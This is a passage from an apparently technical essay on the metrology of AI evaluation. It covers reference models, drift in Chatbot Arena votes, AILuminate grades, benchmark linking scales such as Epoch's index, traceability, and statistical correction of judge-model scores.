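A second reference model, certified at 40.0%, could help to show why the harness scores too low. If the harness rejects 4% of all right answers, this model should score 38.4%. If the harness deducts a fixed 2.8 points, the model should score 37.2%. A cook could check a scale in the same way with a second brass weight. With these uncertainties, though, the laboratory would struggle to tell 38.4% from 37.2%. It would do better to read the answers that the harness rejected, a check that has no equivalent for a kitchen scale.

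### Frozen models on Chatbot Arena

Human graders can also change, and the public website Chatbot Arena has produced good evidence of this. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. Models on the site improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that a typical model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first. Yet voters said both answers were bad in 19.4% of comparisons at the start and 20.6% at the end.

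Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, explain this puzzle with models that Arena had kept frozen by accident. Of the 129 models in its log, 73 had fixed public weights and 33 were dated snapshots that vendors present as unchanging. The study uses the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were frozen, and leaves out 23 model names that could refer to more than one version. It fits a separate starting level for each pair of models and one common trend:

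$$\text{share of "both are bad" votes} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months}$$

Each pair of models has its own $\alpha$, so $\beta$ reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed, and the arrival of better models can't affect it.

The rejection rate averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), or about 21 points a year. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The rate rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

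Choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9 points during 2023, when Arena had far fewer votes.

Chen and colleagues checked three explanations for the trend other than a change in the voters. People might have typed harder prompts, vendors might have run the same models differently, or changes to the website might have encouraged use of the "both are bad" button. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of prompts lowers the trend only to 1.63 points a month, and for easy English prompts it is 1.30. Across 28 versions of the analysis, it ranges from 0.97 to 2.61. The same voters also became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher on their first vote.

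Frozen models can also correct for the drift. Suppose voters reject both answers in 18% of a model's comparisons in January and 26% in June, a rise of 8 points, while rejections on reference pairs rise by 9 points. The model's corrected change is then −1 point. Chen and colleagues tested this method on 18 models with many votes, estimating the monthly shifts for each model from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting those shifts cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models would have seemed to be getting worse. Afterwards, three still did, and one seemed to be improving.

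### How far to trust the Arena result

The figure of 21 points a year comes from many short, overlapping series. Most of the votes (92%) were cast in 2024, and a typical vote came from a pair of models that stayed on the site for about two months. Among pairs that lasted at least six months, mostly older open models, the trend was 1.10 points a month, or about 13 a year.

The log also contains no prompts or answers, so the study can't rule out that requests became harder in ways the difficulty labels miss. The log identifies voters by network address, and several people may share one address. Arena's voters chose to take part, so they may differ from the wider public. The data end in August 2024. The study can't show whether voters raised their standards or just read more closely, or whether better AI caused the change.

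For correcting scores, though, the cause of the trend matters less than whether it affects all models equally. The trend was nearly the same for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs, but it was 2.12 points a month for pairs of open models and 1.41 for pairs of OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots. If that gap is real, an evaluator who used open models to correct the snapshots' scores would overcorrect by more than 8 points a year. But it may not be real, because it is only about twice its standard error and the two groups cover different periods.

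### AILuminate's moving reference

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, has reference models built into its grades. It sends a system prompts about hazards such as violent crime and measures the percentage of responses that violate its rules. As *AILuminate* (2025) explains, the grade depends mainly on this percentage divided by the reference's percentage:

| Grade | Violation rate |
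|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference.

The largest source of error in version 1.0 was the automatic grader, which flagged many safe responses as violations. *AILuminate* argues that comparing systems with a reference greatly reduces the effect on grades, because the same grader scores the reference's responses. The comparison cancels an error that multiplies both rates by the same factor, but wrongly flagged responses add to both rates, which moves grades towards the middle. Suppose a system's true rate is 1% and the reference's is 2%, which should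 earn Very Good. If the grader also flags 2% of safe responses, it will report about 3% and 4%, and the grade drops to Good. Against the same reference, a system with a true rate of 6% would rise from Poor to Fair.

The reference also changes over time, because *AILuminate* expects the best small open models to improve and so raise the standard. Suppose a system violates the rules in 3% of its responses and the reference does so in 4%. The system gets Good. If the next reference has a rate of 1.5%, the same system, unchanged, gets Fair. The standards of Arena's voters seem to have risen in a similar way, but MLCommons made the rise a deliberate part of its design. This suits a buyer who wants to know how a product compares with the current market, and MLCommons describes Good as competitive "given the present state of the art". But the grades can't show whether AI systems became safer from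 one year to the next. To measure that, MLCommons would also have to keep testing an old reference.

### Baseline models in pairwise tests

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard show a judge model two answers to each question, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model. The score is essentially the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) reports that AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The first version of Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts and uses GPT-4-0314, a dated snapshot, as its baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists 72 models scored against that snapshot.

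OpenAI has since shut down both baselines. Its *Deprecations* page gives the shutdown dates as 26 March 2026 for GPT-4-0314 and 23 October 2026 for the last version of GPT-4 Turbo. Evaluators who saved the baselines' answers can still compare new models with them on the old questions, but they can't get baseline answers to new questions. Losing GPT-4 Turbo does more damage because it was also the default judge for both tests, and a judge has to read every new answer. Unless OpenAI grants special access, nobody can now run either test in its default form.

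Some users had already replaced parts of these tests. *Beyond Pairwise* switched the judge to GPT-4.1-mini, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran Arena-Hard with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline. A 40% win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro requires a much stronger model than 40% against GPT-4-0314, but either could be reported as an Arena-Hard score. The tests' agreement with human preferences has also weakened. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that several tests, particularly AlpacaEval, matched Arena's rankings less well than their developers had reported at release.

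The choice of baseline affects the ranking too. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tests each of 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. Five judges also compared every pair of models, making 173,250 comparisons each, to show how well each baseline reproduced the full ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the mid-level Gemma 3 27B scored 0.957 with one of the judges, while the strongest model, o3, scored lowest at 0.818.

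o3 did badly because it beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts reveal nothing about how the rivals compare. A balance with a 20 kg weight on one pan has the same trouble with a letter and a parcel. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that choosing the baseline matters about as much as choosing the judge, and they recommend a mediocre one. But a model that is mediocre today will be weak in a year or two, so the expiry date of a reference model should depend on how many of its comparisons still separate the models under test.

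### Closed models disappear or change

Nine of those 22 baselines are OpenAI models, and OpenAI has either shut down each of them or scheduled its shutdown for January 2027 at the latest. o3 is scheduled to shut down on 11 December 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. In some cases it may sell dedicated access after the shutdown.

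A laboratory can easily tell when a model stops responding, but Google often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, and Google will answer requests for it with another model from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A laboratory that adopted Argon as its reference in October and missed the announcement would see the score jump in December and might look for a fault in its harness. Google Cloud documents that a request for a retired model on its separate service typically returns an error, which is much safer for a reference.

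Companies between the provider and the user can also hide a model swap. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4-0314, the automation platform Make began processing requests for it with GPT-4.1. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* warned users that the platform's menu might still display the old name.

Test conditions can become unavailable, just as models can. Google declared temperature and two other sampling settings obsolete in July 2026, so a certificate that specified a temperature of 0.6 might now describe a run that nobody can repeat.

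A model's behavior can also change without an announcement. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports the same online-shopping experiment on three closed models in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash developed a stronger preference for products in the top row. The experiment measured several preferences in each model, so one significant change could be due to chance. Outsiders can't check whether the model itself changed, because only the provider has the model file.

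### Problems that open weights don't solve

A laboratory that runs an open model on its own machines avoids all of this, but its results will still vary slightly with the hardware. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. A language model performs billions of additions for each piece of text, in an order that depends on the processors and on how many requests they handle at once. A tiny difference in a total can change one word of the answer, which can then change the words that follow.

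A checksum can't detect when a model gives different answers on different machines, since the file is intact. But a reference model doesn't need to give identical answers every time, as long as its average score is stable. Laboratories can run it on several machines and include the variation in the certificate's uncertainty.

When leaked test questions get into the training data of new models, those models' scores rise. A frozen model's score stays the same because the model can no longer learn, so the laboratory may wrongly conclude that the test is still sound.

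A frozen model from before a test's publication can help show whether a newer model has seen leaked questions, if the laboratory also writes fresh questions of the same kind. Suppose the frozen model scores 71% on the old questions and 69% on the fresh ones, so the fresh ones are slightly harder. If a new model falls from 90% to 80%, the extra 8-point drop suggests that it had seen some of the old questions. This is only a rough estimate, because the two models may react differently to harder questions. Keeping the questions secret helps more. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes hidden prompts that keep developers from tuning their systems to the test. If the reference model is open, the laboratory can run it on hidden questions without sending them to anyone.

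The hardest problem is that an old model may not respond to a test as new ones do. Some reasoning models need more than 32,000 tokens to answer a hard science question, while older chat models often stop after a few hundred. If a new harness cuts answers off at 32,000 tokens, an old reference model will still get its certified score, and the laboratory will approve a harness that gives the newest models scores that are too low. Medical laboratories would say that the reference lacks commutability. Keeping several references of different kinds, including a recent reasoning model, reduces the risk. To test for commutability, evaluators can deliberately change the harness and check whether the scores of the references and the new models shift by the same amount.

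### A frozen test set or a frozen model?

Most evaluators already keep the questions fixed. They could also freeze the model, or save a set of answers and have graders mark them again from time to time.

| What stays fixed | Possible causes if the score changes | How the reference ages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model, harness or grader | Questions leak, and strong models approach 100% |
| Model | Questions, harness or grader | New models leave it behind |
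| Saved answers | Grader | New models' answers stop resembling them |

Saved answers are best for checking graders. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-marked items into a judge model's work at regular intervals. The items and human marks never change, so a shift in the judge's marks must come from the judge. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used the same method on people, and found that scientists' ratings of the same research idea changed between two rounds of a study. Chen and colleagues also regard fixed answers as a stricter reference than frozen models, which still receive new prompts every month.

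When a test's questions or tools change, only a frozen model can connect the old results to the new ones. An evaluator who upgrades a test, as Epoch AI did with SWE-bench Verified, can run several frozen models on both versions and publish how much each model's score changed. If all of them gain about 6 points, readers can roughly estimate what an older result would be on the new version. If one gains 2 points and another gains 11, no single correction applies, and the older models need to be rerun while someone still has a copy.

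## Placing different AI tests on one scale

Models that have taken both tests can link two versions of one test, or two tests that have nothing else in common. Evaluators need such links because any one test covers only a narrow range of ability. An early model such as GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and a recent model would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, so neither test can measure how far apart the two models are. Evaluators can instead use a chain of tests in which each test shares some models or questions with the next.

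### Linking through shared models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the capability of the AI model, $D$ is the difficulty of the test and $\alpha$ is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is shallower for a test that mixes easy and hard questions. With a slope of 1, the formula is the Rasch model applied to whole tests instead of single questions.

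The scores alone can't fix the scale, because the formula predicts the same scores if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. These values are arbitrary, like the number of International Units assigned to the first ampoule of a new drug standard.

Suppose test A is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and test B also has a slope of 1. An older model scores 73% on A, so its capability is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. It scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty is also about 1. A newer model, which has never taken A, scores 88% on B. Its capability is therefore about 2 above B's difficulty ($\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$), or about 3. We would expect it to score about 95% on A.

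### How errors pass along the chain

The newer model's capability estimate of 3 depends on the older model's two scores. Suppose the older model had seen some of A's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 62%. Its capability should then have been 0.5, B's difficulty 0.5 and the newer model's capability 2.5. Every other model that evaluators placed on the scale through B would also be half a unit too high. Comparisons between two models that both took B would still be right, because both estimates would be too high by the same amount.

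Random errors add up too. If each of the three scores has a standard uncertainty of 2 percentage points, the scores contribute uncertainties of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.19 units, which combine to 0.23. The score of 88% contributes the most because the curve flattens near 100%, so the same change in score corresponds to a larger change in capability.

Faults in a harness can do much more damage. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that illustrated the answer format with a Chinese character instead of one of the letters A to D. One model then answered in Chinese characters, which the harness couldn't parse. Correcting the prompt raised its score from 58.2% to 83.9%. Another model had lost only 17 of 60,389 answers to the same fault. On a test with a slope of 1, the first model's change is 1.3 units. If that model had been the only link between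 two tests, every model placed through it would have been off by that much.

Using several shared models partly averages out independent errors and lets evaluators check the slope. Suppose a second older model scores 50% on A, so its capability is 0. If B's slope is 1, this model should score 27% on B. If it scores 40% instead, B's slope is only about 0.4, and the newer model's 88% implies a capability of 5.9 instead of 3. The estimate changes this much because the two shared models only cover capabilities from 0 to 1, and the newer model is well outside that range.

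### Changing the anchor and the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores. On the resulting scale, they estimated GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best available models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

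Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates very little. This is reassuring about the fitting procedure, but it is little evidence of whether the scale measures anything. A new anchor should only shift and stretch the scale, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Changing the set of benchmarks is a harder test. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and got a median growth rate of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. They also found that capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish than on benchmarks those developers ignore. This gap is equivalent to two or three months of progress, but it could be due to chance. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the growth rate to 0.42.

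The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But all the random subsets came from one collection, which Ho and colleagues think leans towards maths and reasoning, so we can't tell from them what trend a different collection would give. The weights are also partly accidental, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice.

A single number also does not show which kinds of test a model does better or worse on. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. An evaluator who used only Claude models to link a coding test to an image test would make the image test look too hard relative to the coding test.

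### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, instead of fixing one benchmark. The Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling points of water in the same way. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports 264 rated models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and, for benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions, the highest achievable score counts as 100%.

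The two anchor models have no uncertainty on this scale, just as the old prototype kilogram had none. Errors in their test scores show up instead in the intervals of all the other models. For example, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so this five-point interval covers about four months of progress.

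Slopes affect precision here as well. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4), but a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. For a model near the middle of both tests, an error of 5 percentage points would correspond to 2.5 index points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. Epoch may also revisit the two anchor values. Anyone who quotes an index value should therefore give its date, for the same reason that a mass certificate should name the consensus value it used.

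CAISI, part of NIST, has its own scale, on which a gain of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. A model that solves 50% of tasks would solve 75% after gaining 200 points and 90% after gaining 400. CAISI used this scale to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about 8 months behind the best models. NIST placed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on a separate cybersecurity scale. Only one benchmark, with 41 tasks, linked Kimi K3 to that scale, so NIST gave it a wider uncertainty interval than the other models.

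### Linking through shared questions

School examination boards often link two exam papers by putting some of the same questions in both. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) provides sets of such anchor questions for four kinds of AI behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and resisting pressure to abandon a correct answer. Nine open models attempted every question 40 times. A Rasch model, a statistical method, then gave each question a difficulty, which stays fixed when a new AI model takes the test.

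The Rasch model assumes that all questions have the same slope, so two AI models that answer the same number of questions correctly on the same test get the same ability estimate. *Position* (2025) points out that if the slopes differ, two models with equal accuracy can get different estimates, because the estimates then depend on which questions each model got wrong.

Wang and colleagues removed each of the nine reference models in turn and refitted the scale. A typical question's difficulty moved by about 0.1 units, but one question in twenty moved by more than about 0.3 to 0.5 units, depending on which of the four sets it was in. These shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would typically produce, so the difficulties depend somewhat on which models are in the panel. The removed model's estimated ability changed by at most 0.08 units, because errors on hundreds of questions largely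 cancel.

Models outside the panel's range are harder to place. When Wang and colleagues tested five new models on the four behaviours, 7 of the 20 results fell outside that range. The panel's abilities at refusing harmful requests ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, but Falcon-H1R-7B scored 3.60 on the full set of anchor questions and 4.91 on a shorter test whose questions were chosen to suit the model.

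The team then wrote about 50 new questions that Falcon passed roughly half the time, and used the panel to place them on the scale. With these added to the full set, Falcon's estimate fell to 3.28. But the strongest panel model should pass a question of that difficulty only about 10% of the time, and the weakest less than 2.5%, so the difficulty estimates for the new questions depend on very few successes.

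The stated uncertainties don't account for this problem. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 2.96 on resisting pressure when the new questions were joined to the full anchor set and 2.35 when they were joined to the shorter test, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.04. Those standard errors are calculated as if the difficulty of every question were known exactly and the Rasch model were correct. The gap of 0.6 between the two scores is a better guide to the uncertainty in this model's position.

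Small panels of models are a general weakness. Psychometricians developed their methods for tests with many people and relatively few questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may form clusters. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) describes benchmarks with tens of thousands of questions and only tens or hundreds of models, and warns that methods based only on right and wrong answers become unstable when there are few models. Its method gets more information from each response by also using which wrong option the model chose.

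### How soon the references go out of date

Huang and colleagues' benchmark includes a set of questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven open models got wrong. The models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on this set. The team froze the selection on 24 August 2026 and published this range as the benchmark's difficulty band.

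The band described the strongest available models for about six weeks. By 14 October, the public leaderboard had 108 models, of which 22 scored above the band and only 29 within it. The best scored 91.6%. The band was still correct for the seven models, because neither they nor the questions had changed.

Huang and colleagues distinguish between how long a benchmark can tell models apart and how long its difficulty labels stay accurate. Their questions still tell models apart well, with scores spread over 91 percentage points. A difficulty label needs a date and a list of the models used to set it, and evaluators can update it with newer models without replacing the questions.

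*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a different way of placing new models. The method predicts how a new model will do on harder problems by having a judge model compare its correct solutions to easy problems with those of seven or eight earlier models whose capabilities are known. The strongest reference models seem to matter most, because removing them hurt the predictions much more than removing the weakest did.

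Older references also did worse. On science questions, the typical error for models from early 2026 was about 0.5 units with references from late 2025 (mean squared error 0.25), but about 3.2 units with references from 2023 (mean squared error 10.39). Predictions also got worse for models older than the references, so the problem is the distance between the model and the references, whichever is newer. When the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, judges that had only older references placed their maths ability 2 to 3 units too low.

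This method analyzes solutions, whereas Epoch's index uses scores, so the sizes of these errors don't apply to the index. But the index probably also depends on strong references, because Wang and colleagues had the same trouble with models stronger than any in their panel. A laboratory that can keep only a few reference models should give priority to recent, strong ones.

### Are the steps equal?

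Epoch writes that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on its index. In the index's formula, equal steps in capability multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. With a slope of 1, one unit takes a model from 50% to 73%, and the next takes it to 88%. But Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which the score rises in a straight line with capability up to 100%, and that formula fitted their data equally well. On that scale, the step from 73% to 88% is about two thirds as big as the step from 50% to 73%.

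It is even possible to change the steps without changing any prediction. If we replace every capability and difficulty by its exponential, $c = e^C$ and $d = e^D$, the original formula becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{c^{\alpha}}{c^{\alpha} + d^{\alpha}}$$

and gives exactly the same scores. GPT-4 is now at 5.0 and GPT-5 at 14.2, and a steady gain of 0.55 units a year has become growth of 73% a year. No benchmark result could show which scale is right. Thermometers once raised a similar question, but physicists eventually had a theory of heat to settle it.

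A scale like Epoch's is therefore a convention that evaluators maintain by comparing models with one another. They can use it to rank models, follow trends, and date when one model caught up with another. Stretching the scale doesn't change which model reached a given level first, so a lag in months, like CAISI's figure for DeepSeek, is easier to defend than a gap in points.

Claims about the speed of progress are less reliable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. On a scale with different steps, the acceleration could be larger or disappear. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

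The best support for an acceleration comes from a measure outside the index, METR's estimate of how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to a set level. Epoch found that this measure also accelerated, by 40%, in October 2024. That makes some acceleration in 2024 more believable, although the two measures give different sizes for it, and the METR trend treats every doubling of task length as an equal step.

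## Building a chain of calibrations for an AI score

Scales like Epoch's place AI models relative to one another but don't check the underlying scores. If a judge model grades answers wrongly, its errors carry over into the scale. To show that a score is right, an evaluator has to connect it to a reference for what counts as a right answer, much as a chain of weighings connected the cook's flour to the kilogram.

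### What a traceability claim must contain

NIST's traceability policy, in force since May 2019, adopts the VIM's definition of traceability. It makes the provider of a result responsible for supporting the claim that the result is traceable, and the user responsible for assessing that claim. NIST vouches only for results that it produces itself or through an official programme. Possolo and colleagues add that "traceable to NIST" makes sense only as shorthand for traceable to a standard that NIST maintains, because results trace to standards, not institutions.

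Traceability belongs to a result, so a company can't make its test harness traceable once and then claim traceability for every later score. For example, a score of 80% from March could be traceable, but if the judge model changed in May and nobody has checked it since, the same score from the same harness in June is not traceable.

NIST expects six things for each link in the chain. The table applies them to a chemistry test in which a judge model grades written answers.

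| NIST's requirement | For the chemistry test |
|---|---|
| A clearly defined property | The share of right answers, with the tested model, prompt, settings and scoring rule stated |
| A complete description of the measuring system | The questions, the harness, and the judge's version, prompt and settings |
| A result with its uncertainty | 80%, with a standard uncertainty of 4 points |
| A complete specification of the reference | The expert-marked answers used to calibrate the judge, with a version and date |
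| Checks on the measuring system | Regular reruns of the judge on saved answers |
| Checks on the reference | A second marking of some answers by other experts |

The checks have to continue after the first calibration. *Provenance information in metrological traceability* (White, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older NIST definition under which traceability "only exists when scientifically rigorous evidence is collected on a continuing basis". In the paper's example, a national institute checks its primary standard by measuring the same object with that standard and a separate control standard, then repeating the comparison much later. A laboratory can similarly keep checking a judge model against saved answers that experts have marked.

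### The best available chain

The chain for the chemistry test would start with three chemists, who mark several hundred answers independently using a written protocol, then discuss any disagreements until they agree on one mark for each answer. These marked answers become the reference set. The judge grades the same answers, which shows how often it makes each kind of mistake. The judge then grades the tested model's answers, and the laboratory corrects the score for those mistakes. In the kitchen example, the chemists would correspond to the national institute's kilogram, the marked answers to the brass weight and the judge to the scale.

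Some tests don't need a judge. If the answer is a number, or a program that must pass certain checks, the harness can grade it directly. But someone still has to establish that the answer key and the checks are right.

### Standards for labels

The chemists and the judge produce labels, "right" or "wrong", whereas the kilogram's chain has quantities. A label has no numerical value, so the VIM's definition of traceability doesn't apply to it, as ISO 33406, *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), points out. The standard is for producers of reference materials whose certified property is a category, such as a plant's species. It replaces the chain of calibrations with a documented, unbroken chain of qualitative comparisons.

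A producer can assign a label in several ways, according to the final draft that ISO circulated in 2023. One is by origin, as when a strain of bacteria comes from an authentic specimen and records cover every step up to the final packaging. Another is by measurement. A chemist can identify a plastic by checking that the peaks in its infrared spectrum match a reference spectrum within set limits. Experts can also judge by eye, as botanists do when they compare a plant with preserved specimens.

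These methods also apply to AI tests. A programmer who plants a bug in working code knows the code is faulty because of how it was made. A harness can accept a numerical answer if it is within 1% of the key. A chemist's verdict on a written explanation is expert judgement, which according to the draft usually relies on criteria and reference examples that the field recognises. A panel of chemists therefore needs agreed examples of good and bad explanations as well as good credentials.

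Labels need a statement of confidence too. When NIST used DNA to identify the plant in its ginkgo reference material, it rated its confidence on a four-step scale from "Ambiguous" to "Most Confident", and certifies identities only at the top step. A laboratory that copied this rule would drop every answer its chemists were unsure about. The remaining answers would probably be easier for the judge as well, so the judge would appear more accurate than it is.

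Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, work mainly on programs that sort data into categories, such as types of land cover in satellite images. They propose that such a program give a probability for every possible label, so that the next step in the chain can account for the uncertainty. Suppose a panel gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and ten others a 60% chance. The expected number of right answers is 15, with a standard uncertainty of about 1.8 if the errors are independent. If the panel had labelled all twenty "right", the next user would have counted 20 right answers.

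To summarise the doubt about one label in a single number, Bilson and colleagues discuss several statistics, including the normalised entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_K p_k$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels and $p_k$ the probability of each. It is 0 for a certain label and 1 when all labels are equally likely. For the chemistry answers it would be 0.47 at 90% and 0.97 at 60%. Metrologists haven't agreed on which statistic to use.

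They also disagree about whether assigning a label is measurement. NIST says it is, but the VIM's third edition says that measurement doesn't apply to the properties that labels describe, and calls the process "examination". The draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps this distinction and adds a chapter on labels, with entries for "examination calibration" and "examination traceability". Under the draft, a judge's verdict on one answer would be an examination result, but the share of right answers would be a quantity, because the draft treats counts and ratios as quantities with the unit one.

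### Calibrating the judge

Suppose the reference set has 100 answers that the chemists marked right and 100 that they marked wrong. The judge accepts 90 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, is 90%, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 85%. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers is really right, the judge will accept a share

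$$p = 0.90\,\theta + 0.15\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the same correction as for a harness's grading errors, now in terms of sensitivity and specificity:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. An observed score of 75% becomes $(0.75 + 0.85 - 1)/0.75$, or 80%, and an observed 30% becomes 20%. The raw scores were 45 points apart, but the real gap between the two models was 60. This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out for a model that is right 60% of the time. The judge underrates better models and overrates worse ones.

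The corrected score has three sources of random error. With $q_1$ for sensitivity, $q_0$ for specificity, $n$ for the number of answers graded, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the numbers of right and wrong calibration answers, its standard uncertainty $u$ is given by

$$u^2 = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

For a model with 1,000 graded answers and a corrected score of 80%, the contributions are:

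| Source | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 graded answers | 1.8 points |
| The 100 right calibration answers | 3.2 points |
| The 100 wrong calibration answers | 1.0 point |
| Combined (root of the sum of squares) | 3.8 points |

The calibration accounts for about 77% of the variance, so running more questions would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Even with 100,000 graded answers, it would be 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest changing the mix of calibration answers instead. By their rule, the laboratory should use about 142 right answers and 58 wrong ones, which would lower the uncertainty to 3.5 points with no extra work for the chemists. An uncorrected score of 75% would have had a standard uncertainty of only 1.4 points, but it would have been 5 points too low.

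Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the human votes as the truth. Correction reduced the average error for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could separate only models whose win rates were far apart.

The same correction works for scales with more than two grades, using a table of how often the judge gives each grade to work of each true grade. In a simulation of 1,000 conference papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The simulated judge favoured the middle of the scale and gave that grade to 312, and the correction brought the estimate to 265. But each extra grade means more error rates to estimate, so the laboratory needs more expert marks.

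The error rates apply only to the judge used with the exact instructions it had during calibration. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which model graders changed their verdicts after someone replaced words with synonyms or listed the possible grades in a different order. If a laboratory edits the judge's prompt after calibration, it needs to calibrate again.

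### Is the judge worth having?

The chemists marked 200 answers to calibrate the judge, but they could instead have marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the tested model and reported the share that was right. For a model that gets 80% right, that estimate would have a standard uncertainty of 2.8 points, compared with 3.8 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena data, assuming that the judge could grade unlimited answers, and none of them beat human marking alone. GPT-4.1-mini beat it on AlpacaEval, which suggests that a judge can help on easier grading tasks.

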